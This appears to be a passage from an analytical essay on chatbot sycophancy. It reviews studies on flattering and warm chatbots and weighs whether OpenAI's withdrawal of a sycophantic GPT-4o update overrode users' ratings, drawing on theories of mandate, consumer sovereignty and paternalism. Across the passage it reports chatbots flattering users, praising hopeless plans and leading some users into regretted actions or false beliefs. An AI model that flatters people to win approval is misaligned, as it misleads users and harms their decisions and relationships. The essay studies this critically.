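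The results may also depend on which chatbot the sycophantic one is compared with. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read supposedly neutral replies as agreement. The difference they found may therefore come partly from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologize. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral version, made by having a second model strip validating language from the replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

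They asked different questions from Cheng and colleagues, so the two results can both be right. But their results suggest that the effects in the table would be smaller if the alternative were merely less flattering. OpenAI faced that kind of choice, because the version it restored also flattered people.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The participants in those experiments had one conversation each. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month, in two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, they found a pattern of internal activity that went with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted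 this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm.

In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned them at random to discuss either personal matters or British politics. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

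After each conversation, people in the main trial rated how engaging the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. A developer that stopped its test after one day would have measured a lead almost three times as large as the later one.

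The warm version's lead in approval shrank but never reversed, so Kirk and colleagues found weakening approval rather than disapproval. At the same pace, the lead would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions, but nobody knows whether it would have kept shrinking. People also rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout, so usefulness doesn't explain the extra approval, even on the first day.

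The results for wanting were different. People with a warm version scored about 6 points higher, averaged over the month, on sadness when conversations ended. At the end of the month, they were also more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Sadness grew with all versions, but somewhat faster with the warm ones. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

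The researchers used this sadness as a measure of wanting and compared its trend with the trend in liking for each participant. Over the study, 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some of them had cold versions, so warmth didn't cause all of it. The researchers estimate that one additional person fell into this group for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discussed personal matters and the cold one politics. They describe the pattern as a signal of dependency, but it is based on the direction of people's answers over four weeks and isn't a diagnosis.

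Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact to look for benefits from warmth, and found none. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another), with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. The difference in social health was 0.04, with a margin of 0.06. These margins are narrow enough to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

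Warmth did not make people lonelier in this trial. Press coverage tends to be gloomier. For example, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, an overview for Fortune, writes that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. In the trial, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), but that was an effect of the topic.

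A chatbot can also be warm without being sycophantic. It can joke and claim to have feelings while telling someone that their business plan is bad. The trial is relevant to HH mainly because staff had complained about HH's eagerness to keep the conversation going, as well as its gushing validation.

People liked the moderately warm version best and also grew most attached to it. They found the warmest version less appealing and grew less attached to it. This should worry developers that rely on ratings, because they would have avoided the warmest version but chosen the one that people found hardest to give up.

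### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar trial on sycophancy itself, using a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

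People who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. Unlike the ratings for the warm chatbots, these ratings did not fade. The feeling of being understood rose over the three weeks, and faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. A developer therefore can't assume that users will tire of flattery if an A/B test runs a few weeks longer.

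At the end of the study, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who had used the neutral one. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent as much time with others as before and felt no less understood by them. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the chatbot had come close to matching friends and family at making people feel understood.

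The drop is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They found no difference between the same two groups in several other outcomes, including how ready people were to admit that they might be wrong. The finding needs replication before anyone bases a policy on it. It has one advantage over a measure such as willingness to apologise, because people were reporting on their own lives. But they couldn't report the cause, because each of them had used only one version of the chatbot.

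In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people each had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it often said that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

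The researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles won't do much to protect users. They may be right, but each conversation in this experiment lasted only three rounds, and nobody told the participants about the effect on social satisfaction. Their choice is good evidence of what people want on a first comparison, but not of their considered preference, meaning what they would want after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them. Even on first impressions, the other 45.4% preferred a less flattering chatbot, so a sycophantic default would suit only a little over half of people who come for personal advice.

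### What users thought after acting on advice

Of the four, only Sharma and colleagues offer evidence on what users thought after acting on a chatbot's advice. Their evidence comes from more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with potential for harm drew more thumbs-up than average, across topics and for all three kinds of risk: to users' beliefs, value judgments and actions.

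The researchers then looked at conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief or judgment, or to have acted on the advice. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when the conversation had affected the user's actions or value judgments, but stayed above average when it had affected their beliefs.

Such cases were rare. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, 0.048% (about 720) contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% (about 270) contained signs of an action that didn't reflect the user's own values. The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and say so.

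In the action cases, users had often sent messages written by Claude to a partner, former partner or relative. Some came back to write "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". Some of the people who had adopted false beliefs had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most of them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. The quotations fit this description, but the ratings support it less than they seem to. The classifier treated regret as one sign of a distorted action, so the conversations it picked out were likely to have low ratings. People who sent a message written by Claude and were glad they had would mostly not appear in this group. The figures therefore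 don't show what share of users who follow such advice come to regret it.

Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings of different conversations, probably by different people, so they didn't observe anyone changing their mind and couldn't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Anthropic adds that people tend to rate conversations that went especially well or badly.

In the belief cases, developers can't rely on users to disapprove later. If a chatbot has convinced someone that the neighbours are spying on them, that person may be as grateful a month later as on the first day. Later approval is evidence that the chatbot served the person's interests only if the person has since found out what was wrong.

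### Other ways to read the evidence

Users may have a settled wish to let a chatbot decide. Anthropic points out that users often ask outright what to do or whether they were wrong, and usually accept the answer with little resistance. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't bad in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. If people want to hand over certain decisions and would still want to after thinking about it, a thumbs-up accurately reflects what they want, and there is no gap between their approval and their interests.

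An example that Sharma and colleagues made up to test their methods shows how hard it can be to tell whether users' approval conflicts with their interests. A user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the chatbot to just decide what to do. One reply orders the user to eat something and then work on the report for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but hands the decision back. The researchers' grading system counts the first as disempowering, but many people in that position would prefer it, and would still prefer it the next day. The users who regretted sending a message that Claude wrote clearly had no settled wish to let Claude write it. For most of the other conversations that the researchers flagged, it isn't known whether the users had a settled wish for Claude's help, because they weren't asked later.

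Validation may also give comfort, which is a benefit in itself. In the month-long trial, the warm chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones did. This advantage faded over the weeks and did not lead to better health. But if a user wanted to feel better for an hour and did, the lack of a lasting benefit is no reason to discount their thumbs-up.

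Comfort from a chatbot seems to have limits. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting daily with a supportive chatbot, texting with a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry. The chatbot didn't bring the same psychological benefits as the fellow student. This gives universities a good reason to introduce students to each other, but it is less relevant to overriding users' ratings, because a developer can only choose between chatbots.

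Findings by Cheng and colleagues support a stronger reply to the appeal to comfort. Their participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their own view. Unlike someone who knowingly seeks comfort, a person who mistakes it for an impartial verdict approves of it partly because of a false belief, and might well withdraw that approval on learning the truth. No one has tested this by telling the participants and asking them again.

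A third objection is that the researchers have substituted their own standards for the users'. Cheng and colleagues treat a lower willingness to apologise as harm. Kirk and colleagues are uneasy about people wanting AI companions, and Sharma and colleagues are uneasy about people letting a chatbot make moral judgments for them. In experiments described by PsyPost, the psychologist Steve Rathje and his colleagues had people discuss gun control, abortion and other divisive topics with sycophantic chatbots, and measured how extreme and certain their opinions were. Ibrahim and colleagues report that sycophancy led people to more extreme political views, but the people who hold those views won't regard that as harm.

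Some of these standards are more open to dispute than others. Almost everyone would accept that losing money because of a delusion is bad for the person, and few people want to be lonely. Whether someone should have apologised depends on what happened in the quarrel. Whether it is bad to want an AI companion is a question about how to live, and thoughtful people disagree about it. A developer that relies on a disputed standard can still be right, but it can't present its conclusion as a plain finding about users' interests.

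### What a developer would have to measure

The four studies differ in who judged that something had gone wrong.

| Study | What people approved of | What counted against it | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic advice on a quarrel | More certainty of being right, less willingness to make amends | The researchers |
| Kirk and colleagues | A warm chatbot | Liking faded and attachment grew, with no gain in health | Users reported the fading; the researchers judged the attachment unhealthy |
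| Ibrahim and colleagues | An agreeing chatbot | Lower satisfaction with social life | Users reported the lower satisfaction; the researchers traced it to the chatbot |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations that risked distorting beliefs, judgments or actions | Regret over some actions; false beliefs that users kept | Users in the cases of regret; the researchers in the rest |

Only Sharma and colleagues found users who later said they disapproved, and those users came from a small group selected partly for its regret. Kirk and colleagues found that approval weakened without turning negative. In the experiments on quarrels, people other than the users judged the harm. A developer that cites this research to justify overriding ratings can reasonably say that high ratings are compatible with bad advice, but not yet that most users who enjoy flattery come to reject it.

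To show that, it would have to go back to the same people. OpenAI was well placed to do so in April 2025 because it had already run its A/B test of HH. It could have recorded who preferred HH, waited a month and asked all of them again, including those who had stopped using ChatGPT. It would also have had to show them what they couldn't see from their own conversations, such as HH praising a good business plan and a hopeless one in the same words.

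Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,000 people preferred HH in the first week. A month later, the company shows the two business plans to a random half of them and then asks everyone which version they want. Of those who didn't see the plans, 80% still choose HH, compared with 50% of those who did. The 20% who changed their minds without new information had perhaps tired of HH, or never had much of a preference. The 30-point difference between the two groups is the effect of the information, and it measures how much of the original approval depended on not knowing how HH treated other people. A company that reported only this drop, and not the 50% who still wanted HH after seeing the plans, would be misusing the test.

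Asking users won't reveal any false beliefs they have acquired, so the developer also needs people who can check the facts to read a sample of conversations, with the users' permission. It also needs to decide in advance which outcomes to measure, so that it can't later search through twenty measures for one that supports a decision it has already made. Users could help choose these outcomes. For example, someone who asks for advice about a job could say at the start what a good result would be, and later say whether they got it.

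OpenAI has enough users to test for even small differences. By the standard formula, a test with about 400 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, the test would need about 6,300 people in each group.

Time is the harder constraint. OpenAI replaced GG with HH after about four weeks, so a month-long test of GG would have ended at about the time HH was due. A company could solve this by keeping a small group of volunteers on an older version for several months and comparing them with everyone else.

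Such a test could also weaken the developer's case. If people who had used HH for a month and seen how it treated bad ideas still wanted it, and were doing as well as everyone else, OpenAI would have had no evidence that users' approval differed from their interests. It would have had to defend the withdrawal on other grounds, such as harm to the people its users quarrel with, or its own published rule against flattery.

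## Deciding whether ratings bind the developer

If users' approval never bound OpenAI, the company could set it aside without evidence that it differed from users' interests. On this view, the A/B test gave OpenAI some information about HH, the version it released in April 2025, and the company overturned nobody's decision by setting that information aside.

Whether this is right depends on whether the ratings carried a mandate. A mandate can be a duty to act in a certain way or the authority to act. Someone who thinks OpenAI should have kept HH because users preferred it is claiming that the ratings created a duty. OpenAI came close to claiming the authority when it said it had launched HH because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

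### What gives a vote its authority

Suppose forty households in a block of flats vote on whether to replace the lift. The losing side still has to pay its share, and most people would think that fair even if the old lift had a few good years left. Everyone knew the question and knew that the ballot would settle it. They had at least two real options, each household had one vote, and the rule for counting the votes was set before anyone knew the result.

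Ratings of a chatbot meet few of these conditions.

| Condition | Thumbs ratings | A/B test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A known question | Users judge one reply, not how the model should treat people | Users judge the version they have, not which version everyone should get |
| Awareness of deciding | Users know only that they are reacting to a reply | OpenAI's account does not mention telling participants |
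| Alternatives | The user sees one reply | The user sees two replies in a side-by-side choice; otherwise OpenAI assigns the version |
| Equal standing | People who rate more replies count for more | Depends on how OpenAI draws the sample and counts heavy users |
| A rule fixed in advance | OpenAI chooses how much weight ratings get in training | OpenAI debated what to do after seeing the result |

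Most people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no reason to think they are helping to set the tone of a chatbot that 500 million people use, so it is unfair to hold them to a decision they didn't know they were making.

Someone who rates forty replies counts forty times as much in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as someone who rates one, whereas a ballot counts each person once. An A/B test can do better, because the company can choose participants at random and count each of them once. That would give it a fair estimate of what users like, but the estimate would not bind the company, just as a good opinion poll does not decide who takes office.

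The strongest objection to treating ratings as a mandate is that no fixed rule required OpenAI to follow them. After seeing the A/B test results, OpenAI still "had a decision to make", which it would not have had if the results were binding, and it weighed them against the testers' doubts. In the same post, the company promised to block future launches over such doubts even when A/B tests look good. Since then, users have rated replies under a published policy that allows the company to overrule their ratings.

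The complaints before the withdrawal weren't a vote either. The people who posted screenshots knew what they were objecting to, but they were self-selected, and no rule set how many complaints would trigger a withdrawal. The complaints therefore gave OpenAI no more of a mandate to withdraw HH than the A/B test gave it to keep the model.

### Mandates in real elections

Even a clear election win seldom carries a mandate for any particular policy. So although people accept the results of real elections, which are messier than a ballot about a lift, comparing ratings with those elections wouldn't show that ratings bind the developer on a particular change.

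On election night in 1980, the American vice-president-elect, George H. W. Bush, announced that Ronald Reagan's victory was a mandate for peace, prosperity, opportunity, hope and several other things. As the political scientist Robert Dahl noted in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988), Reagan had won 50.9% of the vote. Dahl breaks the popular theory of the mandate into four claims:

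1. An election gives the winner legal authority.
2. It shows that more voters put the winner first than anyone else.
3. It shows that a clear majority prefer the winner because of the winner's policies and want to see them carried out.
4. The president's policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees.

Dahl accepts the first two claims. The third might be false in any given election, and if it is, the fourth fails too. Dahl cites the political scientist Stanley Kelley, who studied surveys from the landslides of 1964 and 1972. Large majorities of the voters who cared about the issues supported some of the winners' main policies, but no more than 21% of respondents named any one of those policies as a reason to like Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon or their parties.

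HH also bundled new uses of feedback and memory with fresher data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of users prefer HH for its better memory and put up with the flattery, 20% prefer it because of the flattery, and 40% prefer the old version because they can't stand being flattered. HH wins by 60 to 40, although 80% of users would rather do without the flattery. So even if the A/B test had counted as a vote, HH could have won it without most users wanting to be flattered.

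Kelley thought surveys could rescue the idea of a mandate, because researchers can ask voters for their reasons. In his version, the election picks the president and surveys show which policies voters were backing. Dahl agrees that this is possible in principle, but adds that the analysis is complex, may not support the president's claims and usually arrives long after the president has made them. Kelley's own book on the elections of 1964, 1972 and 1980 came out in 1983. A chatbot company has less excuse for such a delay, since it could ask the people in an A/B test within days why they preferred one version.

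In Kelley's account of the theory, a government also should not make major changes that voters have had no chance to consider, except in emergencies. OpenAI concedes that it said too little in its release notes for HH about what had changed. By this standard, the company had a weaker claim to its users' backing when it launched HH than when it withdrew it, because many users had at least seen what the model did by the time of the withdrawal.

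Dahl's scepticism also counts against the developer. He concludes that an election gives a president the right to try to get policies adopted, in competition with members of Congress who were also elected, and that no elected leader is "uniquely privileged to say what an election means". OpenAI regards interpreting its users' feedback as its own responsibility, but only OpenAI has the data, and no body comparable to Congress can contest its interpretation. If ratings need interpreting, a company that keeps them to itself has the privilege that Dahl denies to presidents.

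### Delegates and trustees

Even a real mandate might leave the developer some room for judgment. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who do what their constituents want, from trustees, who do what they think is in their constituents' interests.

Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, delivered in November 1774 just after the city elected him to Parliament. Bristol's other MP seemed to favour letting voters give their representatives binding instructions. Burke replied that voters' wishes "ought to have great weight" with a representative, who should always put their interests before his own. But he said a representative also owes voters his judgment, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion.

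Burke had two main reasons. The first was that lawmaking is a matter of reason, so it makes no sense for people to decide a question before the debate, perhaps three hundred miles from where others will hear the arguments. The second was that Parliament serves the whole nation, so a member should not act on a hasty local opinion that plainly goes against the good of everyone else.

Both reasons apply to HH to some extent. A user who gives a thumbs-up has seen one conversation, while the company can compare thousands. A reply that pleases one user may also be part of a pattern that is bad for other users, or for the people with whom a user has quarrelled. Burke ended by promising to be the voters' faithful friend, adding "a flatterer you do not wish for". A chatbot company can't assume that its users don't want a flatterer, since over half of the people in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments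 chose to continue with the sycophantic version.

Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, traces a difficulty with the trustee's freedom to Burke's idea of an interest. Burke thought interests were objective, and that a wise representative could identify them whether or not the voters did. Pitkin calls one strand of his thinking elitist. In her own view, representatives must be able to act independently, but the people they represent must be able to authorise them and hold them to account, and the two groups should not be in lasting conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* objects that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify people's objective interests. A developer has the same problem when it claims that HH was bad for people who liked it.

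Unlike OpenAI, Burke had been elected by the people he served, and the voters of Bristol could remove him. According to an editor's note to Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, his independence had caused so much discontent by 1780 that he could not win and withdrew from the poll. He then took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which softened the penalty. ChatGPT's users did not elect OpenAI and cannot vote it out. The company can borrow Burke's argument that a good servant sometimes refuses an instruction, but it lacks the authority to refuse that his election gave him.

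### The case for obeying customers

The best argument for following the ratings is consumer sovereignty, the view that buyers' and users' choices should decide what is produced. This argument doesn't depend on treating ratings as votes. Nobody thinks that buying marmalade is voting, yet many would say that a shop should stock what its customers want without asking whether they have thought it through.

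The economist William Harold Hutt popularised the term "consumers' sovereignty" in 1936. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, describes it as an ideal by which Hutt judged economic systems, based on people's power to demand or refuse goods. Other economists had already compared buying with voting. Mises, in *Economic Democracy*, a chapter of a book first published in 1922, calls the market a democracy in which every penny is a ballot paper and producers hold an "imperative and immediately revocable mandate". Producers who ignore what consumers want lose money and eventually their businesses. Mises applied this even to harmful goods, writing that producers supply poison and murderous weapons to consumers who want them.

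Evidence that flattery harms people doesn't refute this view, because Hutt never assumed that consumers know what is good for them. Desmarais-Tremblay reports that he disliked much popular taste but thought people "must be prepared to tolerate" tastes they could not approve of. According to Persky (1993), Hutt paid little attention to consumers' welfare and cared mainly about who holds power in a free society. He thought society would be more stable if consumers held that power. A defender of HH could similarly argue that even if OpenAI knows better than its users what kind of reply is good for them, hundreds of millions of people should not depend on one company's idea of good conversation.

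The economist Robert Sugden has developed the most careful modern version, aimed at the idea that a developer may correct preferences that people haven't considered properly. He starts from evidence that ordinary preferences are unstable. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) reports that people who face the same choice between two options twice within minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, participants first considered a hypothetical payment based on the first three digits of their social security number, then said how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60% more than those below it.

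Some economists infer that policy should satisfy the preferences people would have without such errors. Sugden doubts that these always exist, since the arbitrary answers may not reflect any underlying preference. He also denies that an unconsidered preference is worthless. On a hot day, he might buy a sweet drink only because of where the shop has put the display. He says that, on reflection, he would still value being able to buy it, even though he might no longer prefer the drink.

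Sugden tests the idea on a man called Joe, who likes risk when he is unhappy and avoids it when he is happy. Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket and later sell it back for £9. If he buys it in a bad mood and sells it in a good one, he loses £2. Whatever his mood, Joe would rather never buy the ticket than buy it and sell it back. A planner could prevent this loss by banning the purchase, or by banning the resale so that Joe keeps any ticket he buys. If economists model Joe as two selves, one for each mood, and rank outcomes by the selves' preferences, one of the bans always comes out best.

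Sugden ranks menus instead. One menu is at least as good as another if, for every option on the second, the first has an option that Joe would rank at least as high in any mood. Once Joe owns a ticket, the menu {*y*, *z*} is better than {*z*}, because in a happy mood he would rather sell the ticket than keep it. Complete freedom therefore ranks above both bans, even though it is the only arrangement under which Joe can end up with *y*.

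Some users prefer HH and others prefer GG, the March version it replaced, so under Sugden's rule a menu with both is better than a menu with only one. But neither {HH} nor {GG} is better than the other, because each lacks something that somebody wants. OpenAI replaced one single-item menu with another when it launched HH, and reversed the change when it withdrew HH. Sugden's rule is a reason not to offer everyone the same version, but it gives no reason to choose HH as that version.

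### Why a thumbs-up is not a purchase

Hutt and Mises had markets in mind, and three features of ChatGPT make it hard to apply their arguments to ratings.

Sugden describes consumer sovereignty as producers supplying whatever people want "and are willing to pay for". A buyer gives something up, gets the product and lives with the result, as Joe does when he loses his £2. A user who clicks thumbs-up gives up nothing and gets no product in return, and the rating mostly affects other people, whose chatbot the company may train on it. Return visits are closer to purchases because they take time, and paid subscriptions are closer still. A defender of HH should therefore put little weight on its thumbs-up ratings and more on the finding that its users were more likely to return daily, though people also return to things they struggle to give up.

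One default model also serves everyone, and OpenAI itself wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference". When one person buys wine, others can still buy something else, and Hutt counted it among the market's merits that minorities get what they want as well. If a company gives everyone the version that won an A/B test, the minority has to use what the majority liked. Choosing a default this way is much more like an election than a market, so it needs authority that only a proper vote could supply.

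The third feature is the difficulty of leaving. Mises relied on customers' freedom to take their money elsewhere. Other chatbots are easy to find, but someone who leaves ChatGPT has to learn a new tool and may lose what it has remembered from past conversations. People will put up with a fair amount of flattery, or the loss of some flattery they enjoyed, before going to that trouble. So the fact that most users stayed doesn't show that they approved of HH after its launch or agreed with its withdrawal.

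The sovereign's independence is also in doubt. In *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, a review of Sugden's 2018 book, Mitrouchev objects that people often don't know what they want, especially from new technology, and that firms shape their tastes through advertising and presentation. The economist Frederic Benham, whom Desmarais-Tremblay quotes, had already answered in 1938 that a monarch whom others advise and cajole "remains a monarch none the less". That answer works for advertisements, which buyers can recognise as attempts to sell them something, but less well for a chatbot that praises its users' judgment. Users may take the praise for an honest opinion and then rate the chatbot highly because of it.

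Even in a proper market, consumer sovereignty doesn't oblige any one producer to obey consumers. A company that stops selling something its customers like may be making a mistake, but it hasn't broken a duty to them. Mises says that business owners are free to follow their whims, as long as they bear the losses. The economist Murray Rothbard, who defended free markets as firmly as Mises did, thought the metaphor of sovereignty had misled people. In *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*, he rejects the claim that producers are subject to consumers' rule.

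Sugden's argument still has some force against a developer. His rule is meant for public policy, not a company's choice of products, but it shows that people can reasonably want their passing wishes respected. OpenAI therefore can't dismiss a preference for warm, admiring replies just because users hadn't thought it through. It needs another reason, such as the effect on other people or users' false beliefs about what the praise means. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden also accepts that people sometimes want others to restrain them, though he thinks such cases are exceptional. One example would be a user who asks ChatGPT never to praise weak work and later fishes for a compliment.

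### Evidence and instructions

The argument about mandates depends on Sugden's objection to treating people's choices as information for someone else to assess. A sovereign, he writes, "expresses her will, and her subjects obey". She doesn't report her preferences to an observer who decides how much they count.

An instruction is binding because of who gave it, while evidence matters only for what it shows. A patient's statement that the pain is in the left knee is evidence, and a scan can outweigh it. But if the patient refuses an operation, the surgeon has to comply, however strongly the scan supports operating.

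Someone who writes in ChatGPT's custom instructions that it should be blunt, or cheerful, is deciding how it should talk to them. This fits Sugden's picture of a sovereign well, and a developer needs a strong reason to refuse. A thumbs-up, however, indicates that a reply pleased someone. When a company uses that rating to choose a default for everybody, it also affects other users, over whom the person who clicked is not sovereign.

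If ratings are evidence, the developer still has to weigh them. It collects them to find out how well it is serving people, and ignoring them would be careless at best. A narrow A/B win is much weaker evidence than a wide one, whereas an election's winner takes office whatever the margin. Without knowing HH's margin, outsiders can't tell how much evidence OpenAI set aside.

Evidence is also weak if it would probably have turned up anyway. Suppose, to make up some figures, that 90% of a company's updates are good for users and 10% merely flatter them. The good ones win 80% of their A/B tests and the flattering ones 70%. The odds that an update is good start at 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a win multiplies them by 80/70, which raises the chance from 90% to about 91%. Now suppose that expert testers feel uneasy about 10% of the good updates and 40% of the flattering ones. If they are uneasy about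 this one, the odds fall to a quarter of what they were, and the chance that the update is good drops to 72%. (This assumes that the testers' unease and the A/B result are independent of each other for each kind of update.)

A company that treated the A/B test result as binding would launch the update. If it weighed the result as evidence instead, it would notice that the win provided almost no information about flattery, while the testers' unease provided a good deal. It might still launch, since the update is more likely good than not, but it would have to decide whether to accept a 28% chance of flattering hundreds of millions of people or spend another week finding out.

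### Citing approval only when it suits

Critics can reply that OpenAI treated users' approval inconsistently. It gave that approval as its reason for launching HH, then withdrew HH a few days later despite the same approval. If approval was a good enough reason to launch HH, it should also have counted for something when OpenAI decided whether to withdraw it.

Politicians claim mandates from voters to deflect questions about what they have done, which is partly why Dahl distrusts mandates. He recounts that as the Watergate scandal grew in 1973, Nixon's aide Patrick Buchanan suggested that the president accuse his critics of "seeking to destroy the democratic mandate of 1972". A company that answers every complaint about a launch with its A/B results is doing something similar.

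The charge of inconsistency holds if OpenAI launched the update because it thought users' approval obliged it to, since later embarrassment wouldn't remove that obligation. But if the company treated approval as evidence both when it launched the update and when it withdrew it, the charge fails, because new evidence can outweigh old. OpenAI's explanation fits the second reading better, since it called the launch its own mistake and didn't say that users had asked for the update.

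But if the company uses this defence, it can't share the blame for a bad launch with the people who clicked thumbs-up. The next time it announces that users prefer a new model, it has to admit that they also preferred HH. It also has to be as suspicious of approval when it wants to keep a model as when it wants to drop one. It can show this most easily by writing down before a test what result would count against the model and what sort of finding would override a good result. OpenAI has partly done this by promising to let testers' doubts block a launch, but the promise doesn't specify how strong the doubts must be or what would justify withdrawing a model that is already in use.

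OpenAI seems to accept that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are not votes on how ChatGPT should behave. In its first explanation of the withdrawal, it wrote that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, to learn how users would like it to evolve "not just interaction by interaction, but over time". Its longer post three days later did not return to this idea. The closest it came was a plan to let interested users try some models before launch and comment on them directly. Those users would at least know that they were testing a model. But they would be volunteers, and OpenAI did not promise to follow their judgement, so this plan too would give it better evidence without giving anyone a vote.

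A developer could get a real mandate from users on some questions by showing a random sample of them how two versions treat a range of people, telling them that their choice will set the default, and committing to the result beforehand. That would be a reasonable way to settle how chatty ChatGPT should be or how many emoji it should use, but a bad way to settle whether it should congratulate someone for stopping their medication, because the people most at risk would be a small minority of the voters.

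## Testing an override for paternalism

A developer with no duty to follow users' ratings can still wrong those users if it sets their ratings aside because it thinks they can't judge what is good for them. Some users liked HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, and could complain that OpenAI had treated them this way. Users could make the same complaint whenever a company gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings less weight in training, though few would find out.

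Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what paternalism is. Philosophers disagree about that, and the verdict on OpenAI changes with the definition.

### Two definitions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person treats another paternalistically by doing something, or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

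1. The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The one who acts does so only because they believe it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

In a 2011 book, the political philosopher Jonathan Quong defines paternalism without referring to liberty. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* sets out his definition, under which an act is paternalistic if it aims at someone's good in a decision they face and is motivated by a negative judgment about their ability to handle that decision well, even assuming they have the relevant information. The judgment may concern their reasoning, willpower or emotional control. If Quong refuses to lend someone £50 for fear that they will spend it on heroin, he is being paternalistic, even though the money is his.

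| Condition | Withdrawing HH | Giving thumbs ratings less weight in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interferes with liberty or autonomy (Dworkin) | Doubtful, since users had no claim to HH | No, unless the company misleads users about what their ratings do |
| No consent (Dworkin) | True of users who hadn't asked for the change | True of nearly everyone, since few know that the weight exists |
| Only for the person's own good (Dworkin) | Probably not: OpenAI had other reasons too | Depends on why the company does it |
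| Aims at the person's good (Quong) | Yes, at least in part | Usually |
| Negative judgment of ability (Quong) | Only if OpenAI thought that informed users would still choose badly | Only if the company thinks users can't resist flattery |

### Whether a new default restricts anyone

Dworkin calls the liberty condition the trickiest of the three. Threatening people, lying to them and withholding information they have a right to clearly interfere with their liberty. But he also imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anyone's liberty. ChatGPT's users had no claim to HH either, and they had used it for less than a week.

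OpenAI took away an option when it withdrew the April update, but it had also taken one away when it replaced the March version with that update, and it didn't ask users either time. If replacing one default with another counts as interference, OpenAI interfered with its users twice in a week, and every company that updates an app interferes with its users too. It seems better to say that neither change took away a liberty that users were entitled to.

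Changing the weight of ratings is even further from interference. Everyone can still click thumbs-up, and nobody has a right to have that click carry a particular weight. The exception is a company that tells users their ratings will shape the model and then quietly stops using them, because users could fairly expect to be told.

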